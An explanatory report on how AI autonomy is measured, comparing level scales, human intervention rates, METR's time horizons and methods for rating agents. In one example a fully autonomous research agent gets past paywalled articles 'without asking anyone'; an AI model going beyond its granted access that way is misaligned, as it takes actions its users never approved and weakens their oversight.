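# Measuring AI autonomy by levels and by human intervention rates

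## What a measure of autonomy is meant to capture

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which it decides and acts without human direction or oversight in a given deployment. Evaluators measure it in two ways. They either place the system on an ordered scale of levels, from human control to independent operation, or count how often a person steps in and divide by the amount of operation, such as miles, hours, actions or tasks. Both kinds of measure are familiar from self-driving cars, and developers and researchers now also apply them to AI agents.

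In this report, an agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling another program or sending a message. The word has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that researchers use it both for a system that only calls tools and for one that pursues a long objective by itself, which makes their results hard to compare. The word "autonomy" has the same problem.

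### One agent, two firms

Suppose two firms use the same coding agent with the same language model. At Firm A, a programmer must approve every action, including each file edit and command, before the agent carries it out. Firm B has turned on automatic approval, so the agent works through the job while a supervising programmer watches and can stop it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both options. It waits for manual approval by default but lets users turn on full automatic approval, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

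Which firm has the more autonomous agent depends on the kind of autonomy being measured. The firms are equal in capability, meaning what a system can do regardless of its permissions, because they have the same agent. Firm B's agent has far more granted autonomy, the independence that the design, settings and permissions allow. Exercised autonomy, the independence that the system shows in actual use, is harder to determine because it requires a record of the agent's work, not just its settings.

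Here is such a record, with invented numbers, for one job of 400 actions at each firm.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 400 | 400 |
| Approvals | 392 | 0 |
| Refusals | 8 | 0 |
| Answers to the agent's questions | 0 | 10 |
| Interruptions by the supervisor | 0 | 6 |

At Firm B, the agent had permission to do the whole job alone, but it stopped ten times to ask something and the supervisor stopped it another six times, so it exercised less autonomy than the firm had granted. At Firm A, the agent could do nothing without a person's consent. How independently it worked in practice depends on whether the programmer read the 392 requests before approving them, which the table doesn't show.

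Published definitions of autonomy differ along these lines. Lassiter and Bent treat it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is close to capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which is granted autonomy. Anthropic uses the word for the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and treats it as emerging from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises. The two firms tie under the capacity definition, and Firm B ranks higher under the design definition. Ranking them under Anthropic's definition requires looking at the records. Evaluators who agree on the facts could therefore rank the firms differently if they use different definitions.

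People often give more latitude to systems that do good work, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that capability may influence autonomy, but they argue that it need not. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. As an example of a weak agent with a great deal of autonomy, they describe one that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums with nobody watching. They conclude that evaluators should measure capability and autonomy separately. The two firms support this conclusion, because evaluators could not use any benchmark score to distinguish Firm A's deployment from Firm B's.

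### What levels and rates each describe

A level of autonomy is a category on an ordered scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, for instance, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An evaluator assigns a level by judging how decisions are supposed to be divided between the user and the system. The evidence is mostly in the system's design, settings and permissions, so levels are best suited to describing granted autonomy.

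An intervention rate answers a question about events: how often did a person step in? With I for the number of interventions and E for exposure, meaning the amount of operation, the rate is

r = I / E

An intervention is any human event that counts under the metric's stated rule, so the same work can produce very different intervention rates under different rules. If every human event in the table counts, Firm A has 400 interventions in 400 actions, or 100 per 100 actions, and Firm B has 16, or 4 per 100. If the rule counts only the times a person overruled the agent, by refusing an action or interrupting, Firm A has 2 per 100 actions and Firm B has 1.5. The ratio between the firms' rates falls from 25:1 to 4:3.

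The wider rule includes the approval gate, the point at which the agent must wait for permission, so it partly measures how Firm A configured the product. The narrower rule comes closer to counting disagreements between person and machine. Either rate can be worth knowing, but it is close to useless if readers aren't told which rule produced it.

### What the number belongs to

A measure of autonomy can describe a model, a product, a task or a deployment, and the result depends on which one is measured. Both firms use the same model, so any figure for the model is the same for both. The product is the model together with its tools, interface and default settings. If the default is manual approval, an evaluator who rates the product as shipped will describe Firm A fairly well but Firm B badly.

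Pooling data across customers makes this worse. If half of the vendor's customers work like Firm A and half like Firm B, on jobs of equal size, the rule that counts every human event gives the product a rate of 52 per 100 actions, which matches no customer's own rate.

The share of tasks that agents complete on their own varies widely by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports a share of 79% for monitoring the training runs of AI models, 35% for launching such runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Any single figure for "OpenAI's agents" averages over these differences, so it would change if researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, even if the agents' success rate on each type of task stayed the same.

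The deployment is the unit that best fits the definition of autonomy. It consists of one system with particular permissions, doing particular work under a particular supervisor. It is also the hardest unit for outsiders to observe. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, but it sees only individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models, and a person may later review the results without Anthropic seeing it. Evaluators therefore tend to measure the unit they have records for and then make claims about a different one.

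### Scales, reliability and validity

Levels, unlike rates, form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Level 4 is above level 2, but that does not make it twice as autonomous, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

Because autonomy levels only give an order, some ordinary arithmetic, such as averaging, isn't valid on them. Suppose one vendor has two products, at levels 1 and 4, and a rival has two at level 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the rival looks ahead. Relabeling the five levels as 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 preserves their order, and so loses no information, but it changes the averages to 4 and 3, which puts the first vendor ahead. The result depends on how the levels are numbered, so it doesn't show a difference between the products.

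Saying how much more of something there is requires at least an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses the Celsius scale as an example, since each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. He argues that AI capability has no such scale, because benchmark scores and other measures capture things that are related to capability but not identical to it. The same problem applies to autonomy. Anthropic had a model rate the autonomy of individual agent actions from 1 to 10. The company treats the scores as comparative indicators that mean little individually. That is a careful reading, but Anthropic also averages the scores within groups of similar actions, which makes sense only if the steps are at least roughly equal.

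A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so one value can be described as a multiple of another. Intervention rates are on a ratio scale because four interventions per 100 hours is twice as many as two, and zero means that nobody intervened. But the scale measures how often people intervene, so a system with half the intervention rate of another is not necessarily twice as autonomous.

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, such as when two raters who examine the same system reach the same result. If they place 50 deployments on a five-level scale and choose the same level for 40, they agree in 80% of cases, and the other ten show where the definitions leave room for opinion. Intervention counts need the same check, because one rater may count an exchange as an intervention when another considers it a quick clarification.

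A measure is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. A highly reliable measure can still be invalid. Any two clerks would agree that Firm B's intervention count fell to zero in a week when the supervisor was on holiday, but they would be wrong to infer that the agent had improved. Automated raters can err just as consistently. When Anthropic checked by hand how a model had classified human involvement in agents' actions, the classifications of no involvement were nearly always correct, but the model sometimes classified an action as having human involvement when it had none. Running the same classifier again would probably reproduce these errors, so agreement between the two runs would not show that the classifications were correct.

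### Why task length is a different quantity

Readers mistake the time horizon for a measure of autonomy more often than any other figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

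METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p for a task that takes a human time t. With the durations on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

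p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. If h is 120 minutes and b is 1, success reaches 80% only at 30 minutes, which is why the level of reliability has to accompany any horizon. Nor is the curve a promise about each task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours that agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

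The time horizon measures capability by how long tasks take humans. METR rejects reading it as the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic notes that METR also tests models with no human interaction. Every agent therefore has the same full latitude during a test, and the intervention rate would be zero for all of them. Firm A's and Firm B's agents have the same time horizon.

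The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes for the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new values generally lay within the earlier confidence intervals, which is some evidence that the estimates are reliable. By May the best models were too capable for the set to measure well, and METR marked values above 16 hours as unreliable.

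METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The headline figures have circulated mostly through the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That pace would mean a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. Results were weaker on the update's more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows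 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

The horizon's validity as a measure of capability on real work is still debated. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Rough interpolation puts the 50% point a little above two hours, far less than a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that projections from METR's data overstate those lengths by factors of 33 and 41. Others made these projections by extrapolating from a general capability index, so the factors do not measure an error in METR's own results.

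Some of the gap probably comes from how METR measures human time. Its times are for people new to the task, like a freshly hired contractor, and METR thinks they overstate what an expert would need. A task that METR rates at a week may take much less time for someone who already knows the code.

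## The main scales and how each places a system

Depending on the scale, a higher level of autonomy can mean that the machine makes more of the decisions, that the person has less responsibility, or that the machine does more of the work. The same system can therefore rank low on one scale and near the top of another, even when both ratings are correct.

Suppose an economist asks an AI research assistant for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, a request much like the running example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The assistant works like this:

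- It searches the web and academic databases without asking, and keeps a log that she can open.
- It sorts and summarises what it finds, then offers her three lines of inquiry, and she picks one.
- It writes and runs the code for the analysis and drafts the report, but it waits for her permission before buying any dataset.
- She can pause it and send comments, but she can't edit its work or take over.
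- The vendor's instructions tell her to check its references and figures while it works.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles in jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. It set out ten levels for how much of such a job a computer takes over. The table paraphrases the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

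| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
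| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The scale uses different criteria to separate neighbouring levels as it goes up. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer leaves open. At level 5 the computer can also act, but only after the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person afterwards.

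Moving from level 5 to level 6 greatly changes any later count of human events, even if the person disagrees equally often. If a computer proposes 400 actions and the person objects to eight, the count is 400 responses at level 5, as at Firm A, and eight vetoes at level 6.

The research assistant's level on this scale depends on the decision being rated. It is at level 3 when it offers lines of inquiry and at level 5 when it proposes buying a dataset. Its searches are at level 8, because the economist learns what it looked for only if she opens the log. The ten levels apply to one decision at a time, so an evaluator who wants one number for the whole assistant must first choose which decision to rate.

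### Rating four functions separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens observed that the ten levels mostly describe deciding and acting, and that computers also help people at earlier stages. They divided the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision) and rated how automated each one is, from low to high.

For gathering information, a system that only points a sensor is near the low end, while one that filters the incoming data and hides some of it from the operator is higher. A display that predicts an aircraft's future path is an example of automated analysis. For acting, the example is a photocopier, where a person can sort and staple the pages by hand or leave some or all of that to the machine.

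On this model the research assistant rates high on gathering, analysis and acting, but low on deciding, because the economist picks the line of inquiry. These separate ratings describe the assistant much better than any single number, but they make systems harder to rank. For example, a stock-control program might read one figure a day, the number of boxes on a shelf, and order more whenever it falls below 20. The program gathers little and analyses almost nothing, but it decides and acts alone. Neither system is more automated overall, because each rates higher than the other on at least one function. An evaluator could force a ranking by weighting the four functions, but the result would depend on the weights chosen.

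The four ratings were meant mainly for designers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised them to consider first how a given degree of automation affects the people working with it, such as their workload, situation awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its errors. A designer following this advice might automate gathering and analysis heavily but keep a person in charge of risky decisions, which is roughly how the research assistant's vendor has divided the work.

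### SAE J3016 as a decision procedure

The best-known levels come from driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually known as J3016, defines six levels from 0 to 5. Four questions are enough to reach any of them:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at level 0 (no driving automation). If it does only one of the two, it is at level 1 (driver assistance).
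2. If it does both, does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there? If the driver has to do that, the feature is at level 2 (partial automation).
3. If the feature does all of the driving, who takes over when it fails or is about to leave its operating conditions? If a person must be ready to, the feature is at level 3 (conditional automation).
4. If the feature handles that as well, are its operating conditions limited? If they are, it is at level 4 (high automation). If it can drive on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage, it is at level 5 (full automation).

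The scale covers only "sustained" automation, so it excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Choosing the destination doesn't count as driving. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. In one of SAE's examples, a car has adaptive cruise control and lane centring, both at level 1, and a level 3 feature for traffic jams on motorways. Its owner drives to the motorway, turns on the traffic-jam feature and drives again after the exit, so the level changes during the trip.

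The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is the hardest to see from outside, because at both levels the system does all the driving. At level 3 the user must remain ready to take over when the system requests it or when something in the vehicle evidently fails. At level 4 the user is a passenger. With a level 4 motorway feature, the user will usually choose to drive when the motorway ends, but if she does nothing, the system must bring the car to a safe stop. A level 3 system must also hand over as soon as the user asks, while a level 4 system may delay.

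J3016 ranks features by which parts of the driving task they are responsible for, so a feature can reach a high level while doing something easy. SAE's examples at level 4 include a feature that parks the car after the driver has got out and a shuttle that follows a set route around a corporate campus. A level 3 traffic-jam feature may well face harder driving, but it ranks lower because a person must be ready to take over.

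### Levels assigned from design intent

An evaluator can't determine a J3016 level by watching a car. According to the standard, the answers to its classifying questions "cannot be empirically derived". The system's design and the instructions to the user together set the roles of the user and the system, and a malfunction or a careless user doesn't change them. For example, SAE says that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role, even though he is neglecting it.

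Under SAE J3016, the manufacturer determines a feature's level and defines its proper use, so an observer cannot identify the level just by watching the car drive. If a car travels 500 kilometres without anyone touching the controls, it could have a level 4 feature, or a level 2 feature that happened to need no correction while the person in the driver's seat was supposed to be supervising throughout. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from an industry research consortium, set out a method for sorting features into the SAE levels and found that correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of proper use.

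A J3016 level describes granted autonomy, in the sense used for the two firms. Exercised autonomy does not change the level, however long the system's record.

The current edition of SAE's standard dates from April 2021 and replaced that of June 2018. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent, and ISO still lists it as published. Work on a successor has been under way since August 2023, according to the German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. Anyone who cites a level should name the edition, since the definitions have changed before. The 2021 text, for instance, allows a purpose-built driverless vehicle to be at level 3 if a remote user stands ready to take over, whereas earlier editions limited such vehicles to levels 4 and 5. SAE also lists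 "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, although most people who speak of levels of autonomy have its standard in mind.

J3016 covers only road vehicles, but Lassiter and Bent note that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted its structure to AI agents. A loose translation puts the research assistant at level 2. It does the searching, analysis and writing, much as a level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but the vendor expects the economist to watch for errors as it works. To offer a level 3 assistant, the vendor would have to design it to detect its own failures and alert her in time, and tell her that she need only respond to those alerts. An assistant that got every reference right for a year would still be at level 2 if its design and the vendor's instructions stayed the same.

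### The AI's role

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes two scales for AI in general. The main one rates how close a system comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The other rates autonomy by the role the AI plays, starting at Level 0, which is work without AI.

At level 1 the AI is a tool: a person controls the task and uses the AI for routine parts of it. At level 2 it is a consultant that takes a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, and it coordinates goals and tasks with the person as they work. At level 4 it is an expert that drives the interaction, while the person gives guidance and feedback or does some subtasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

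A system's level rises with the initiative it takes. At level 2 the person starts each exchange, at level 3 the person and the AI share the initiative, and at level 4 the AI has most of it. On this reading, the research assistant is at level 4, because it runs the project and the economist guides it. Someone who gave more weight to the economist's choice among the three lines of inquiry could argue for level 3, because she and the assistant settle the goal together. The role descriptions don't resolve this, so two careful raters could disagree.

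### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang turned the question around and defined their five levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What distinguishes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
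| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, and the user may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs consent to something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent neither needs nor accepts input, and the user has only a log and an emergency off-switch |

Their version of the research assistant has the same model, tools and environment at every level, and only the design of the interaction changes. For example, when an article is behind a paywall, the level 2 agent tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip the article. At level 4, the agent collects the sites that need a login, asks the user for the passwords, and ignores whatever it still can't open. At level 5, it finds another way without asking anyone.

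The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on what the agent asks the user. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent has already picked a format, such as a casual document in bullet points, and asks only for confirmation. By this test the economist's assistant is at level 3, since it asks her for direction. It can't be at level 2, because she has no means of taking over.

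The role names can mislead. Firm A's programmer approves every action, unlike the approver at level 4, who gives consent only now and then. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe approval before execution as a feature of level 1, but Firm A's agent doesn't fit that level neatly either if it plans the job itself. Product names can also mislead. OpenAI sold an agent called Operator, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang put at level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

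They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and that may be another AI agent. If the economist's assistant worked for a second agent that answered its questions and chose the line of inquiry, the assistant would remain at level 3 even with no person involved. Anyone using the level to judge human oversight therefore needs to check who the user is.

The two scales also differ in how they relate capability to autonomy. Lassiter and Bent report that Morris and colleagues suggest AI reaches higher levels of autonomy as its general capability grows. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that strong capabilities make agents useful at every level, including the lowest, so a developer may have good reason to build a very capable level 1 agent.

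### The share of work that AI does

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) takes its model from labour economics. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found O\*NET's entries too broad for AI research. The first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

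Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks done at companies that develop the most advanced AI. The tasks fall into six categories, one of which covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters working and keeping public services available. Epoch AI's staff then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it.

A task gets 0 if AI adds nothing, and 1 if AI is occasionally convenient, such as for looking something up or polishing a text. At 2, AI assists by speeding up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it completes the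 whole task with little or no human involvement.

The rubric mixes several criteria. The step from 1 to 2 depends on how much AI helps, and the step from 2 to 3 mostly on how much of the work it does. The steps above 3 depend mainly on how closely a person directs it. AI that needs less direction usually also does more of the work and helps more, but a slow AI might finish a task alone without saving anybody time. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to produce them.

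This scale also differs from the others in that it rates current AI in general on a given task, though it can also rate one system on one task. Anthropic has since applied the rubric to its own research. The economist's assistant rates 4 for producing the report because it does most of the work from a short request while she supervises.

The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. Suppose the evaluator splits the report into five tasks. Finding sources rates 5, because the assistant does it alone. Summarising them rates 4, as does the combined task of analysing the data and drafting. Choosing the line of inquiry rates 2, and checking the references rates 0, because the economist does that alone. The assistant then leads or works alone on 60% of tasks. If the whole report counts as one task, the figure is 100%, although the assistant and the economist have done the same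 work. Epoch AI's answer was to split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times, which is sensible but requires a forecast of when AI will automate each part.

### How scales multiply, and what "level 3" means

New scales keep appearing, often for a single field. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) has four levels for AI in biology and medicine. At level 0, scientists use AI models only as tools, and at levels 1 to 3 the AI is a research assistant, a collaborator and then a scientist. The scale sorts agents by how well they form hypotheses, run experiments and reason, so it ranks capability at least as much as autonomy. The economist's assistant can't be placed on such a scale from its description, which covers what the assistant is allowed to do but not how well it does it.

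*From Prompts to Context* (2026) has only three levels of collaboration with generative AI: tool, partner and autonomous agent. A partner helps shape the work under human guidance, while an autonomous agent receives mainly goals, constraints or success criteria and plans the rest. The economist's assistant falls between these two levels because it plans most of the work but asks her to make a choice partway through.

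*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead ranks agents by how they are built. Its levels rise as the user supplies less input and the developers write less of the code. This scale works when both decrease together. At Firm A, they don't if the model chooses each step instead of following code written in advance, because the programmer still has to respond to all 400 actions.

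The scales also converge to some extent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for firms that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles of Feng, McDonald and Zhang and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

With so many scales in use, "a level 3 system" means very little by itself.

| Scale | What it ranks | What level 3 means | The economist's assistant |
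|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, acts and informs | The computer narrows the options to a few | 3, 5 or 8, depending on the decision |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Automation of each of four functions | No overall level 3 | High on gathering, analysis and acting, low on deciding |
| SAE International | Responsibility for parts of driving | The system does all the driving in limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over | 2, by analogy |
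| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | The AI is an equal collaborator | 4, arguably 3 |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | The agent leads and consults the user | 3 |
| Epoch AI | AI's share of a task, and how closely a person directs it | AI does large chunks under close direction | 4 for the whole report |
| *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* | Proficiency in research | The AI is a scientist, the top level | Unknown without tests |
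| *From Prompts to Context* | The AI's part in a collaboration | The third and top level is an autonomous agent | Between partner and autonomous agent |

Depending on the scale, level 3 can mean a computer that draws up a shortlist or an AI that works as a scientist. On Epoch AI's rubric, a person closely directs the work at level 3, whereas in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme the agent has already taken the lead.

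The scales' shared vocabulary causes more confusion than their numbers, because the same word can refer to the AI in one scale and the user in another. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which a person calls on at level 2, while in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, it is the user, whom the agent calls on at level 3. A vendor who advertises a "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean one that answers the user's questions or one that runs the project and asks the user questions. "Collaborator" is less ambiguous because it can describe both the AI and the user, but it is level 3 for Morris and colleagues and level 2 for Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

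### Choosing a scale

The choice of scale should depend on the decision the level will inform. An insurer, a regulator or an employer writing a job description usually needs to know who must notice a failure and who must respond to it. J3016 is the best model for that, because its main boundaries fall where one of those duties passes from the person to the system. The evaluator will need the developer's statement of what the user is supposed to do, and should report a missing statement as a finding, because without one nobody can tell whether a person who looked away was neglecting a duty.

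Levels based on the user's role are more useful for setting permissions, designing an interface or planning how much staff time an agent will take. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels correspond to things a developer can change, such as whether the user can edit the plan, whether the agent asks open questions and which actions need consent. Sheridan and Verplank's levels are more exact when one kind of action, such as spending money, carries most of the risk. A firm could require level 5 for every purchase and leave the assistant's searches at level 8.

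The share of tasks that AI automates is the natural measure of how much human work AI has replaced and how fast that is changing, and Epoch AI suggests tracking it. If 12 of 60 tasks were rated level 4 or higher one year and 24 were the next, the share rose from 20% to 40%. Renumbering the levels in the same order could change their average but not this share, because the same tasks would still pass the threshold. The comparison requires the same list of tasks in both years.

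A level chosen for one purpose can mislead when used for another. The economist's employer might read that the assistant rates 4 on Epoch AI's rubric, meaning it leads the work, and conclude that she can stop checking its references. But the rubric describes how the work is divided now, and that division includes her checking. The assistant is still at level 2 by analogy with J3016, so she remains responsible for catching false references even if she stops checking for them.

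## Assigning a level to a system

Two evaluators using the same scale can still assign one system different levels. They may look at different versions of it, rely on different evidence or interpret the definitions differently. They can avoid most of these disagreements by agreeing on the version, the evidence and the meaning of the definitions before either assigns a level.

### The procedure

Suppose Firm B, whose coding agent works on automatic approval, wants to place it on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels.

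The evaluator first specifies what to rate, in enough detail for someone else to rate the same thing. For example, the evaluator might write "the agent on automatic approval, doing maintenance jobs in October" rather than "our coding agent", because the firm may also use the agent with other settings on other work.

Next she collects the settings, the firm's instructions to its supervising programmers and the records of, say, 100 jobs. She should draw the jobs at random, because if she asks the programmers for examples, she will probably hear about the ones that went unusually well or badly.

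She then needs a written rubric, because most published definitions are too short to apply directly. In the job described earlier, Firm B's agent stopped ten times to ask questions, and whether it is at level 3 or level 4 depends on what it asked. Asking which of two software libraries the programmer prefers points to level 3, while asking for a database password points to level 4. The rubric should include examples like these and tell raters what to do with a job that contains both kinds of question or has incomplete records.

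At least two people, preferably not the agent's builders, then rate the jobs without seeing each other's answers. The evaluator measures their agreement before they discuss the jobs, since discussion tends to produce agreement whether or not the rubric is clear. The raters can then settle the disputed jobs and rewrite the parts of the rubric that caused the disputes.

Finally, the evaluator should aggregate the results by reporting the share of jobs at or above a given level, not an average level. She also has to decide how much weight to give each job, which can change the result a great deal.

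### Measuring agreement

In this invented example, two raters place 100 tasks at level 3 or level 4.

| | Second rater: level 3 | Second rater: level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: level 3 | 60 | 15 |
| First rater: level 4 | 10 | 15 |

They agree on 75 tasks, or 75%. But they would agree on many tasks even if each of them handed out levels at random in the same proportions as before. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

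κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The first rater chose level 3 for 75% of tasks and the second for 70%, so by chance they would both choose level 3 for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of tasks and level 4 for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. That makes p_e 0.60. Kappa is then 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375, a little over a third of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1).

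Their totals suggest much closer agreement than that. The first rater puts 25% of the tasks at level 4 and the second puts 30% there, but they agree on only 15 of the 40 tasks that at least one of them put at that level. The totals are close because the disagreements mostly cancel out, with 10 tasks put at level 4 by only the first rater and 15 by only the second.

This may be good enough for tracking a trend, as long as each rater's leanings stay the same over time. It isn't good enough for deciding which tasks can run without a supervisor, because that decision depends on the individual ratings.

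Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every task is at one level. Suppose two raters assess 100 tasks and both put the same 96 at level 3. Of the other four, the first rater puts two at level 4 and two at level 3, and the second does the reverse. They agree on 96% of tasks, but the agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. The raters may be competent, but the sample has too few level 4 tasks to show whether they can recognise one. It is therefore best to publish the whole table of ratings along with kappa.

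On a scale with several levels, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 as no worse than one between levels 3 and 4. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose nearby levels, but deciding how much credit to give means assuming distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define.

### Inspecting the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents without running them, by inspecting the orchestration code, which is the software that passes inputs and outputs between the language model, its tools and the user. This is cheaper than running an agent to see what it does and avoids the harm that a run can cause. A rater with access to the code can also do it before release.

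To try the method, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Two of the attributes in the table, actions and environment, belong to impact, meaning the consequences of what a system can do. The other three belong to oversight, meaning how people monitor and direct the system. The table gives the number of applications at each level in the researchers' consensus scores, along with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to three or more raters.

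| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy | Applications (lowest / middle / highest) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A container that protects the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
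| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, but with a set limit | No set limit | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Most of the scores come from settings in the code. For example, developers can set AutoGen's "human_input_mode" to "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three levels of the human-in-the-loop attribute. For actions, an application gets the highest score unless its developer has disabled code execution.

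Overall, Fleiss' kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement, but it was only 0.30 for actions. They explain that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes it harder to work out what an agent can do. Lopsided scores may also have contributed, since eight of the ten applications ended up at the highest level and kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for human involvement were almost as lopsided and their kappa was 0.65.

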